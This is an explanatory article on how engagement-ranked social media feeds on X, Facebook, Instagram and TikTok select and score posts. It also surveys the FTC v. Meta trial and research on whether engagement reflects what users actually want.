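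Mixing in strangers' posts also means that users take longer to get through their friends' posts. The FTC cites testimony from Tom Alison, the head of Facebook, that catching up with all one's friends can take a long time when strangers' posts lie between "ten or 20 friend posts". Meta uses the additional time to show more ads, so it profits from strangers' posts even when someone came only to see their friends' posts.

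The District Court rejected the idea that Meta was pushing Reels on unwilling viewers. Reels carry fewer ads than the rest of the feed and cost Meta revenue in the short term, so the court thought it would make no business sense to force them on people. (It also relied on evidence about what users want, which is a separate dispute.)

This doesn't rule out the advertising explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone spends 20 minutes a day on a feed with one ad a minute, and so sees 20 ads. The company then adds short videos with one ad every two minutes. If the videos replace ten of the 20 minutes, the user sees 15 ads. If they add ten minutes, the user sees 25. The company can therefore show more ads in total with fewer per minute, provided that the videos mostly add to the time people spend rather than replace time on the original feed.

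In an experiment, Meta withheld Reels from some Instagram users and found that those who had Reels spent almost 50% more time in the app. The court cited this as evidence that Meta was giving people what they wanted, and Meta may well have been doing so. But the result also shows why an advertising company would accept a loss at first. The court noted that Meta's projected rate of return had gone up as its apps became more like TikTok and YouTube.

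### Feeds of AI-generated video

Feeds of strangers' posts still depend on people to make those posts. In September 2025, Meta and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, launched feeds of videos generated by software. Meta added its feed, Vibes, to its AI app, while OpenAI released a separate app called Sora. In both, users could type a description of a scene to get a short clip, or scroll through clips that others had made this way.

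People who open Vibes or Sora have asked for AI-generated video, so neither feed counts as injected content while it stays in its own app. These users lose little control over their existing feeds. But Meta let people post Vibes clips to Instagram and Facebook as Reels, where the recommendation software can show the clips to anyone. A user who has never opened Vibes may therefore find its videos between two friends' posts.

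Facebook's users were angry in 2006 about how they appeared in other people's feeds, and the same issue came up with Sora. Sora's users could record their face and voice and decide who was allowed to put them in a video, which gave them more control over their own likeness than over what they watched.

The FTC argued at the trial that AI-generated content could not stand in for posts from people's real-life friends and family, and a clip of an invented person does seem a poor substitute for a sister's photo of her new flat. Generated video competes more directly with the strangers' videos that had already replaced such photos in the feed. Novelty was also not enough to keep OpenAI's generated-video app, Sora, going, and the company announced in March 2026 that it would shut the app down.

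## How does an engagement-ranked feed decide what to show?

When Rosa opens X, software picks a few dozen posts for her from everything people have recently published there. X is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), but other feeds work in broadly the same way. According to Edelson, Haugen and McCoy, all five platforms they compared share three stages. The software gathers candidate posts, scores them, and then assembles a feed based on the scores and the company's other goals.

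### Finding the candidates

Posts from followed accounts are easy to gather. According to the description X (2026) published with its code, a system named Thunder keeps all users' recent posts in memory and supplies each user with the ones from accounts they follow. The software doesn't need to predict what Rosa likes at this point, because she has already chosen which accounts to follow.

Finding suitable posts by strangers is harder. X uses two neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. One turns Rosa's details and her record of likes, replies and other actions into a list of numbers called a vector. The other turns every post into a vector of the same length. The software retrieves the posts whose vectors best match Rosa's. To measure the match, it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter)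 Post* explains that the total is high when the two vectors point in the same direction.

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, one for baking and one for football. Rosa's is (0.9, 0.2), the sourdough clip's is (0.8, 0.1) and the football clip's is (0.1, 0.9). The sourdough clip scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and the football clip scores 0.27, so the software ranks the sourdough clip higher. Real vectors are much longer (256 numbers in the small demonstration model that X released in May 2026), and the networks learn what each number represents during training. An engineer can therefore see that a post is close to Rosa's vector but can't tell her why.

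### Predicting what the user will do

Next, X uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots such as Grok, to predict how Rosa would respond to each candidate. From her history, the model estimates the probability that she will like the post, reply, repost it, follow its author, mute the author, report the post, and so on. A post's score doesn't depend on the other candidates. X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning that its staff no longer tell the model which facts about users and posts to consider.

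Meta lists some of the signals its models use, and the lists for the two kinds of content are quite different. For connected posts, Meta predicts, among other things, whether a user strongly intends to interact with a particular connection. The signals for this include how much the user has searched for that person and what share of the user's comments were on that person's posts. Meta also predicts whether the user will scroll past a post, based partly on how often they have hurried past the same friend's posts in the last seven days.

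A user usually has no relationship with a stranger for the software to examine, so it relies more on topics and habits. To predict whether a user will like a post, Meta counts their likes on posts about that topic in the past 30 days. It also predicts how long they will look at the post, whether they will send it to someone privately and whether they will take a screenshot. To predict screenshots, it uses a list of the posts they have captured in the past 180 days. I doubt many users would guess that Facebook keeps track of their screenshots.

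### Adding up the predictions

The software has to turn these predictions into one number so that it can sort the posts. The usual formula is a weighted sum:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + … + (weightₙ × probabilityₙ)

Each probability is the model's estimate, learned from data, of how likely the user is to take a certain action, such as replying. The company sets a weight for each action based on how much it values that action, and actions such as blocking have negative weights.

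In 2023, Twitter published the weights its algorithm used to rank posts. No major platform had done so before, according to Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Twitter changed the weights soon after. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the revised weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with. Negative feedback, such as tapping "not interested", had a weight of −74, and a report −369. X has since replaced these weights, but researchers still use some of them. For example, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) simulates X's feed with the old values for likes, retweets and replies.

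Suppose two strangers' posts are competing for a place in Rosa's feed. One is a photo of a garden in bloom. The other says that people who bake their own bread are show-offs. Rosa is much more likely to like the photo, but she is more likely to reply to the insult. The probabilities below are invented, and the weights are Twitter's from 2023.

| Action | Weight | Garden: probability | Garden: points | Insult: probability | Insult: points |
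| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 8% | 1.080 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.1% | −0.074 | 1% | −0.740 |
| Score | | | 0.161 | | 0.360 |

The insult easily outscores the garden, although Rosa is five times as likely to like the garden and ten times as likely to dismiss the insult. Nearly all of the insult's positive points come from the chance that she will reply. The garden would score higher only if the chance of her dismissing the insult rose to about 1.3%. So someone who argues with posts they dislike, instead of tapping "not interested", may well get more of them. The weight of 75 made this worse by favouring authors who argue back.

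The weights multiply predictions about what one viewer will do, not counts of what other people have done. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of X's newer code, uses this to correct a popular claim that one report cancels out 468 likes, which was based on a report having a weight of −234 and a like 0.5. Reports are also very rare, so they need a large weight to have any effect. A 0.01% chance that Rosa will report a post lowers its score by 0.0234 points, about as much as a 5% chance that she will like it adds. The high weight on replies likewise partly offsets their rarity, and doesn't prove that Twitter thought one reply was worth 27 likes.

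### What X changed in 2026

X published the code for its new Grok-based system on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Researchers told Engadget that the release was not transparent enough for them to understand how X works. The working weights came on 13 August, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like").

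By JOPR's reading, a like still had a weight of 0.5 in August, but the weight of a reply had fallen from 13.5 to 5. Copying a post's link had a weight of 20, as did replying to an original post when the viewer and the author follow each other. This favors friends' posts that are likely to start a conversation. Peter Mick, an X user who follows each release, put the weight of "Not interested" at −43.2 in his thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

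With these weights and the same probabilities, the garden scores 0.100 + 0.050 − 0.043 = 0.107, and the insult scores 0.020 + 0.400 − 0.432 = −0.012. The order has reversed, although neither Rosa nor the model's predictions about her have changed. The comparison is rough because the real formula adds up many more predictions (about sixty, by JOPR's count) and the negative feedback of 2023 may have covered more than one button.

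X also began to reward the time people spend looking at a post. In 2023, Narayanan was pleased that Twitter's formula appeared to leave this out, since people slow down for trashy posts they would never choose to share. The August code adds 0.004 points for each second a user is predicted to spend looking at a post. If Rosa is predicted to spend 25 seconds looking at the insult, that post gains 0.1 points, as many as the garden post gets from its likes.

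X has continued to adjust the formula. In October, Musk announced two changes that would make the feed depend less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. Mick found that by early December the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" had reached −55.72. X had also started to label posts that fish for replies, and it says these posts get no credit for predicted replies. Mick couldn't confirm that this rule was in force because one switch was missing from the public code. Outsiders also can't check that X runs the code it publishes, as several readers objected in the comments on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

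### Facebook's and TikTok's formulas

Facebook announced in January 2018 that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". The Wall Street Journal later obtained internal documents showing how Facebook scored these interactions. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or a reshare with text earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how close the two people were. Twitter later gave replies a similar weight, 27 times that of a like.

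Facebook staff found that the change had rewarded outrage. According to the Journal's 2021 report, they warned that publishers and political parties were changing their posts to provoke more reactions, and that misinformation, toxic content and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Facebook gave predicted reshares less weight when ranking posts about politics and health, but Zuckerberg was reluctant to go further if it meant fewer interactions.

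The angry-face reaction is better evidence of what a weight can do, because Facebook changed the reaction's weight and looked at the result. The Washington Post reported, also in 2021, that Facebook had for a time counted the reaction as five likes. The company's data scientists found in 2019 that posts with many angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. Facebook cut the weight to zero in 2020, and users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content but were as active as before.

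TikTok's formula became public through a document for its staff that The New York Times described in December 2021. In simplified form, it was:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(play time) × V(play time) + P(play) × V(play)

P is a predicted probability, E is the expected play time, and V is the value TikTok assigns to each result. The article did not give the values, so we can't tell from the formula whether a comment counts for more than an extra ten seconds of viewing. But because the formula includes play time, TikTok can personalise the feed of someone who never taps anything. As Edelson, Haugen and McCoy point out, the app shows one video at a time until the user swipes, so TikTok can measure how long the user was willing to watch each one.

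### From scores to a finished feed

Companies adjust the ranking to stop one author from filling the top of the feed. Otherwise, if Rosa's favourite author had published eight times that morning, those posts might take all the top places. According to JOPR, X reduces the score of an author's second post to 62.5% of its original value, the third to 43.75%, and later ones towards a minimum of 25%. In 2022, Meta described a simpler rule for Instagram, which allowed no more than three posts in a row from the same account.

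X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, so such a post needs a starting score a third higher to tie with an original post from a followed account. X applies the same reduction to replies and reposts from followed accounts. The software can also raise one new post by an author with few followers to around fifteenth place.

Before scoring posts, X removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts they have blocked or muted. After scoring, it picks the top 50 posts, checks them for problems such as spam and violence, and shows 35, according to JOPR. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow have to pass 26 checks that don't apply to posts from followed accounts. This seems sensible, since wrongly flagging a followed account's post as spam would hide something the user had asked for.

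Advertisements go in last. Before adding them, X works out which posts are safe for brands, and it may rearrange the ranked posts so that each ad appears beside suitable posts. Staff can also overrule the ranking. Leaked TikTok documents cited by Edelson, Haugen and McCoy describe "heating", in which employees push a video into For You feeds until it reaches a target number of views.

### Why strangers' posts raise the stakes

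A feed of connected posts draws on a small pool. The pool is about 500 posts in Facebook's main ranking, and only a handful for someone like Rosa, who follows four accounts. For X, Particle News' *X Open-Sources Grok-Powered Recommendation Code for For You Feed and Ads* describes a pool of over 100 million posts, which the software cuts to roughly 1,500. JOPR puts the reduced number at a few thousand. By either figure, the software rejects almost all posts before the ranking model ranks them.

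The same formula can have much stronger effects when it ranks a bigger pool. Suppose one post in 10,000 is almost perfectly suited to making Rosa lose her temper and reply. Among 500 posts from accounts she has chosen, there will usually be none. Among 100 million there will be about 10,000, enough to fill her feed for months. The large pool also has far more sourdough clips that she would love, which is the main argument for searching it. But it also contains more posts that the model has overrated, and sorting by score brings those to the top.

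The evidence about what Rosa wants also gets weaker. When she follows the library, she knows it and can undo it. An inferred interest is part of a vector that she can't read, and it may come from a video she watched out of boredom or disgust. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy note that many critics' safety worries are about unconnected content, but say they know of no rigorous research comparing the safety of different feed designs.

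### The feedback loop

On X, Rosa's new likes and replies join the history that the software looks up when she next asks for posts, so they can influence her feed long before anyone retrains the model. Records of users' behaviour also become training data for later models. Narayanan considers data much more important than code here, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than two copies of the same algorithm trained on different data.

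Ranking by engagement can turn a slight preference into a feed mostly about one subject. Suppose half the videos in Rosa's feed are about rents and half are about gardens, and she engages with 12% of the first and 10% of the second. If the software divides each new batch in proportion to her engagement with the last one, rents make up 55% of the next batch. After ten batches they make up 86%, although her tastes haven't changed. The software also collects less and less data on whether she would enjoy gardens, because it shows her fewer videos about them.

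Anger could spread through the same mechanism. *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment published by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI in response to the January release, argued that Musk need not tell programmers to favour populist posts, because a model trained on people's reactions can learn that anger holds their attention. This explanation is plausible, but reading the code can't establish how strong the effect is on X.

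Several things limit this effect in real feeds but are missing from the rents example. People get bored, some of them tap "not interested", and designers add rules for variety. Recommendation software also shows some posts that don't match a user's known interests, to find new interests. Engineers call this "exploration", and they call using known interests "exploitation".

### How much of a TikTok feed does past behaviour explain?

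Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, tried to measure the balance between the two. They used viewing histories that TikTok users had requested under European data-protection law and donated to researchers. For each of 220 users, they examined 1,000 recommended videos and labelled a video "exploit" if it had one of seven links to the user's past, such as sharing a hashtag or creator with a video they had liked among the previous 50.

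By this test, a little over half of the videos counted as exploitation. But some matches happen by chance because popular hashtags turn up everywhere. When the team shuffled videos between users, about 20% still qualified, as did 31% of the videos shown to five automated accounts that behaved at random. After allowing for chance matches, Vombatkere and colleagues concluded that TikTok was exploiting known interests in 30% to 50% of the videos, which would mean that at least half of what people saw was not a response to their earlier behaviour.

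That conclusion depends heavily on hashtags. TikTok's software could match a video to a user through the video's music or pace, or through the habits of similar viewers, and the audit would still count it as exploration, so the true share of personalised videos may be higher.

The team also compared the quarter of users with the most exploitation to the quarter with the least. The first group had liked 14% of their videos and the second 3%. Videos from followed creators made up 30% of the first group's feeds and 2% of the second's. The groups differed less in how much of each video they watched, at 93% and 84%. Vombatkere and colleagues concluded that liking and following were the main drivers of personalisation. But likes and follows were among the links that made a video count as exploitation, so people who used them often were bound to score higher. An earlier Wall Street Journal investigation,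 which the paper cites, used over 100 automated accounts and found that watch time alone had a strong effect.

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments and often failed to reproduce their results. When accounts liked videos at random, TikTok showed them a wider range of topics at first and turned strongly to exploitation only after about 1,000 videos. When accounts signalled their interests by watching, personalisation rose steadily. But among the real users in the 2024 audit, the share of exploitation levelled off after the first hundred videos. The two studies measured different accounts in different ways, but TikTok may also have changed its software between them. If so, even a careful audit can go out of date within a year or two.

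## Does engagement reveal what people want?

In May 2025, Judge Boasberg put this question to Scott Hemphill, the New York University professor who was the FTC's chief economic expert in its case against Meta. Hemphill had testified that users still wanted to see their friends' posts and that Meta was neglecting them. But users were spending more and more time on strangers' videos. "Shouldn't we assume that's what they want", the judge asked, and treat the supposed neglect as Meta following its users? Hemphill replied that Meta decides what its feeds contain, and that there was still a great deal of friends' content even if its share was falling. Lauren Feiner, who covered the trial for The Verge, wrote that Boasberg had been told throughout to watch what users do and discount what they say.

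A revealed preference is what an observer infers someone wants from their behavior, while a stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. Ranking by engagement relies mainly on revealed preferences. If these are a good guide to what users want, a feed full of strangers' posts may be the feed they would have chosen.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Michigan Public's *Meta and the FTC face off in court over monopoly claims* (2025) reports that Meta's lawyer, Mark Hansen, argued on the first day of the trial that people use more of something when it becomes better. "That's economics 101," he said. Nobody has to open Instagram, leaving is free, and rival apps are easy to open, yet people keep coming back. Some apps also offer a feed limited to friends or followed accounts, but the little evidence available, such as the figure for TikTok's Friends tab, suggests that few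 people use it much.

In Meta's test of Reels, Instagram users who had Reels spent longer in the app, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it, according to the District Court. If people had felt that strangers' videos were wasting their time, they would probably have come back less.

The court had little faith in surveys. Users' opinion of Meta improved when Zuckerberg announced plans to give away much of his wealth, and it varied between countries where the apps were identical. The court observed that asking people how they feel about Exxon Mobil reveals very little about its oil. This is a good reason to ignore surveys about Meta's reputation, but a weaker reason to ignore people who say which posts they want, since they are describing the product.

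Behaviour can also be hard to interpret, because a choice shows only what someone prefers among the options available. If Rosa opens Facebook and watches strangers' videos for 20 minutes, she evidently prefers them, at that moment, to closing the app. She may still prefer a feed with more posts from her sister, as Hemphill's answer implied. Separate following feeds only partly solve this, because they are rarely the default. Feiner reported that Boasberg raised another difficulty in court, suggesting that Facebook's tab for friends' posts could let the company show even fewer of them in the main feed.

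Facebook had tested whether people wanted more posts from friends by raising the number of these posts by 20% for some users and cutting it by 20% for others. Time spent hardly changed in either group. The court concluded that "marginal posts from marginal friends" were not what drew people in. But the same result implies that Facebook could have shown people the extra friends' posts they asked for in surveys with almost no reduction in time spent.

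In a separate experiment from 2021, users shared more original posts but spent less time on Facebook and opened it less often. The FTC's lawyer suggested that this was bad for Facebook because people who had seen all their friends' posts would leave and so see fewer ads. But Tom Alison, the head of Facebook, thought users might be missing something they cared about even more, such as posts from a support group. We can't tell which of them was right from records of visits and time spent.

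Hemphill's own behavioural evidence had a similar weakness. According to Hemphill's trial slides in *FTC v. Meta* (2025), more than 99% of Facebook's daily Reels viewers and about 95% of Instagram's also used Feed, Stories or both in one week of April 2022. Hemphill took this to mean that friends and family remained central to both apps. But Boasberg asked how time in the feed could show a wish to see friends when so much of the feed came from strangers.

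### Two selves in one session

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host assumes the guest loves them and refills the bowl, but the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right. Like the host, the platform in their model wants to make people happy, but it can see only how long users stay, so any harm comes from misreading behaviour and not from the pursuit of profit.

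The model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it still wants to see more.
- *W* is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time that one post takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants another.
- *p* is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next post without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness".

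A session has two phases. During the first, the reflective self is enjoying the posts, and gains *v* − *W* from each. This phase lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average. In the second, the reflective self has had enough and gets nothing more from the posts, but still loses *W* each time because the user could be doing something else. The user can leave only when a post fails to hook the impulsive self, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average. Adding the two phases together gives:

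expected posts seen = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self decides whether to open the app. If the expected net value is negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero.

Suppose a post is worth 1.5 to Rosa's reflective self, her alternative is worth 1, and *q* is 0.9. She then wants ten posts on average and gains 0.5 from each, or 5 in total. The table shows what happens as the company picks posts with more power to hook her. The numbers are invented.

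| Chance that a post hooks her | Posts she wants | Posts after that | Total posts seen | Net value to her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 75% | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 80% | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 83.3% | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 90% | She stays away | | 0 | 0 |

Rosa's engagement rises by half while the value she gets falls to zero. At 90% she would see 19 posts and end up 4 points worse off, so she quits, and the company sees one of its most engaged users suddenly leave. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, engagement always peaks where the app is worth nothing to the user.

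Suppose instead that the company makes the posts more interesting, so that she wants 14 on average and none of them hook her. The company again sees her sessions grow from 10 posts to 14. Her net value rises from 5 to 7, whereas it fell to 1 when moreishness lengthened her sessions to 14 posts. The company can't distinguish the two cases by session length alone.

Some moreish posts may also be better. If the value of a post to Rosa rose by 0.04 for every ten-percentage-point increase in moreishness, she would do best when half the posts hooked her. She would then see 11 posts and get a net value of 6. A company maximising engagement would keep raising moreishness until nearly 90% of posts hooked her, at which point she would see almost 19 posts and get no net value.

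Adding strangers' posts to a feed makes it easier to keep users engaged because the platform has more posts to choose from. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform with a vast pool of posts to a host who can precisely engineer chips to make guests eat as many as possible.

The model doesn't show whether a real feed is more like chips or salad. It also assumes that the reflective self is right about what Rosa wants, which a defender of revealed preference would dispute. It does give some support to the District Court. In the model, the reflective self chooses whether to open the app, so how often people visit is better evidence of value than how long they stay, and Instagram users with Reels did visit more often. But that inference fails if people also open apps on impulse.

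### Asking users about the posts they get

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 American Twitter users about tweets from their own timelines in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The team also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

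Users rated tweets from the ranked timeline only slightly higher than those from the chronological timeline, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary). They rated the ranked timeline's political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's tests had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked timeline, so for political posts the revealed and stated preferences conflicted. The ranked timeline's political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations.

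These results don't show that people disliked the ranked timeline as a whole. But a system built to work out what each person wants should surely do much better than a list of the newest posts, as judged by that person. The comparison also combines two changes, since Twitter's main timeline both reordered tweets and added some from accounts the user didn't follow.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, avoided this problem by studying only how X ranked posts from accounts that users followed. They recruited 715 American users in autumn 2024, used an AI model to label the values expressed in posts, and compared these with each person's stated values. The 19 values included tradition, caring and the preservation of nature.

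Users' values matched those in posts from the accounts they followed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.302 on a scale from −1 to 1. But their correlation with the values that X's ranking favoured was −0.150. The users had apparently chosen accounts that suited them, and the ranking then promoted posts that suited them less.

A likely explanation is that different kinds of engagement mean different things. People's likes and reposts correlated with their values (0.22 to 0.41, depending on the action and the user's party), but their replies barely did (−0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans). Twitter's published formula weighted replies heavily, which could explain the mismatch. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) similarly describes behavioural data in general as dominated by quick, emotional reactions.

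But the evidence on replies is thin. Epstein and colleagues had labelled data on only 961 actions by 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement. In a second study, the correlation with the values X favoured was again negative for Democrats, at −0.199, but very slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.037. Values are also an indirect guide to what people want from a feed, since someone can care deeply about nature and still open X to follow football.

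### Paying to use less

Economists distrust survey answers partly because the answers have no consequences for the people who give them. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment that instead looked at what people do when they can limit their own future behaviour. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

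Some participants could set daily time limits for each of these apps. The limits took effect the next day, and once someone reached a limit, the phone blocked the app. Limits were optional, but 89% of those offered them set one, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they were already using their phones exactly as much as they wished.

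Another treatment tested whether using the apps was habit-forming. For three weeks, the experimenters paid some people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, and use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these people were still spending 12 minutes a day less than the control group, because cutting back had made it easier to keep using the apps less.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that 31% of the participants' use, or 48 minutes a day, came from self-control problems made worse by habit. The estimate relies on an economic model. The time added by self-control problems also varied widely, from less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% had expressed no wish to change how much they used their phones, so inferring preferences from behaviour may work quite well for them.

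The experiment gives reason to doubt that opening an app is always a considered decision. More than 70% of participants said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up. The original paper, *Digital Addiction* (2021), found signs that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems. In the Kleinberg model, Rosa stays away when a visit would leave her worse off. If she underestimates how long she will stay, she will open the app anyway, and the company will never see the sudden departure that would have warned it.

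These results don't isolate the effect of strangers' posts or of ranking, because participants limited whole apps and even their web browsers. The experiment also took place before Facebook had Reels. Allcott and colleagues guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, and they think simply offering the feature would have had less effect.

Even so, the results weaken Boasberg's contrast between what users say and what they do, because setting a limit, or paying for one, is also something users do. If Rosa sets a 30-minute limit in the morning and resents it in the evening, her choices conflict, and someone still has to decide which of them a feed should serve.

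### Using an app and wishing it away

Leaving a platform is also less attractive when friends stay, so it's misleading to say that people could simply leave. Even John List, an economist who testified for Meta, had written in a book that members of social networks were "almost shackled to these platforms" by the benefits of having so many other users. When an FTC lawyer brought this up, List answered that all apps have network effects that can lead to lock-in, according to the legal news service MLex.

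*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people might use a platform that they would prefer did not exist. The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to go without TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they told the students that they would later draw a random sum and offer it to anyone who had asked for that much or less.

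| Average value that users placed on four weeks of access | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If everyone else at their university keeps using it | $55 | $47 |
| If the researchers also ask other participants to stop | $39 | $37 |
| If the alternative is that all participants stop together | −$24 | −$6 |

The figures come from the team's later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (2026). The first row shows the usual measure of a product's worth to its users, and TikTok does very well on it. The last row is negative because users would, on average, pay to have the whole group, including themselves, switch off.

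Together, the averages suggest how the trap works. Compared with a campus without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off when everyone uses it, and $79 worse off when everyone else does and they alone do not. They are therefore $55 better off using it if everyone else does, though they would be better off still if nobody did. On this reading, much of TikTok's apparent value comes from avoiding being left out.

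The result is less clear-cut for Instagram. Only 46% of its users put a negative value on having it, against 60% for TikTok. But when the researchers asked directly whether people would prefer a world without the platform, 57% of Instagram users said yes, against 33% of TikTok users. The first measure concerned a month off the app along with one's classmates, and the second a world in which the app never existed, so the answers need not match. Still, the proportion of TikTok users who count as trapped clearly depends on the question asked. As a check, the researchers also asked about a maps app, and only 5% preferred a world without it.

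Fear of missing out was the main reason students gave for still using a platform they wished didn't exist. It was cited by 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users. This trap doesn't depend on strangers' posts and could be at least as strong in a network of only friends. It undermines the argument that relies on users' freedom to leave, but it doesn't show that users who stay would like a different mix of posts.

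### Do people know what they want?

Stated preferences can be unreliable too. People may describe the feed they think they ought to want, with more news from the library and fewer dog videos. They may also answer carelessly, especially after rating about 20 tweets in a row, as participants in Milli and colleagues' study did. The team included attention checks but could not rule out fatigue.

The results from Milli and colleagues offer some reassurance that people weren't just trying to sound high-minded when they said what they wanted to see. When the team re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person had asked for, the timeline became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much as before towards opponents. People trying to sound high-minded would presumably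 have asked for less of both. The result also suggests that a feed built on stated preferences may not be fairer. The team had only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so a larger pool might give a different result.

People may be better judges of their own tastes than platforms assume. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that people predicted their own ratings more accurately than recommender systems did. But ratings are self-reports, so this finding would not persuade someone who trusts only behaviour.

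Measuring the gap between what people say they want and what they engage with requires some arbitrary choices. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gave young adults one minute with a mock feed of eight posts, then asked them to divide ten coins among the posts according to what they would like in an ideal feed. It recorded a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but had given that kind of content one coin or none. An even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so giving a single coin is weak evidence that someone didn't want the content. Someone might also open a dubious story to check it or laugh at it.

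Regret is also an uncertain guide to what people want. In *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), people rated individual sessions on their phones, and average regret ranged from 1.70 for LinkedIn to 3.80 for YouTube, with TikTok at 3.61. Regret was therefore high for the apps best known for recommending strangers' videos. But it correlated only weakly with how long a session lasted (0.20) and how meaningful people found it (−0.18), and more strongly with staying longer than intended (0.48). People can evidently regret how long they stayed without thinking that what they saw was worthless.

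Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year for American social-media users, and cite estimates that a single platform provides its users with between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year. But such estimates usually assume that other people keep using the platform. Measured that way, the students in the experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues also got a great deal of value from TikTok, even though on average they would have paid to get rid of it.

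## What happens when the algorithm is switched off or changed?

Researchers can find out how a feed affects people by changing it for randomly chosen users and leaving it unchanged for the rest. If the groups are large, they should differ in little except the feed, so the feed probably explains any difference that later appears between them. Social scientists call this a field experiment when it takes place on a live platform with people's own accounts.

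Andrew Guess of Princeton University and colleagues ran the best-known experiment with Meta during the 2020 US election. They gave some users a feed with the newest posts at the top and left the rest with the usual ranking. About 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the university's school of public affairs. Facebook's feed still contained relatively few posts from strangers, so the change there mainly affected the order of posts.

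In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to stay on either X's For You tab or its Following tab, which in 2023 showed posts from followed accounts in time order. Switching tabs changed both the order of posts and the accounts they came from. About a quarter of the participants had already been using the Following tab, so the team could test the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

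Other researchers kept a ranked feed but changed the ranking. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later version in *Science*, 2025) used a browser extension to intercept each person's For You feed and move hostile political posts further down. In a parallel trial, the researchers inserted extra hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. Two only reordered posts, and three also added new ones.

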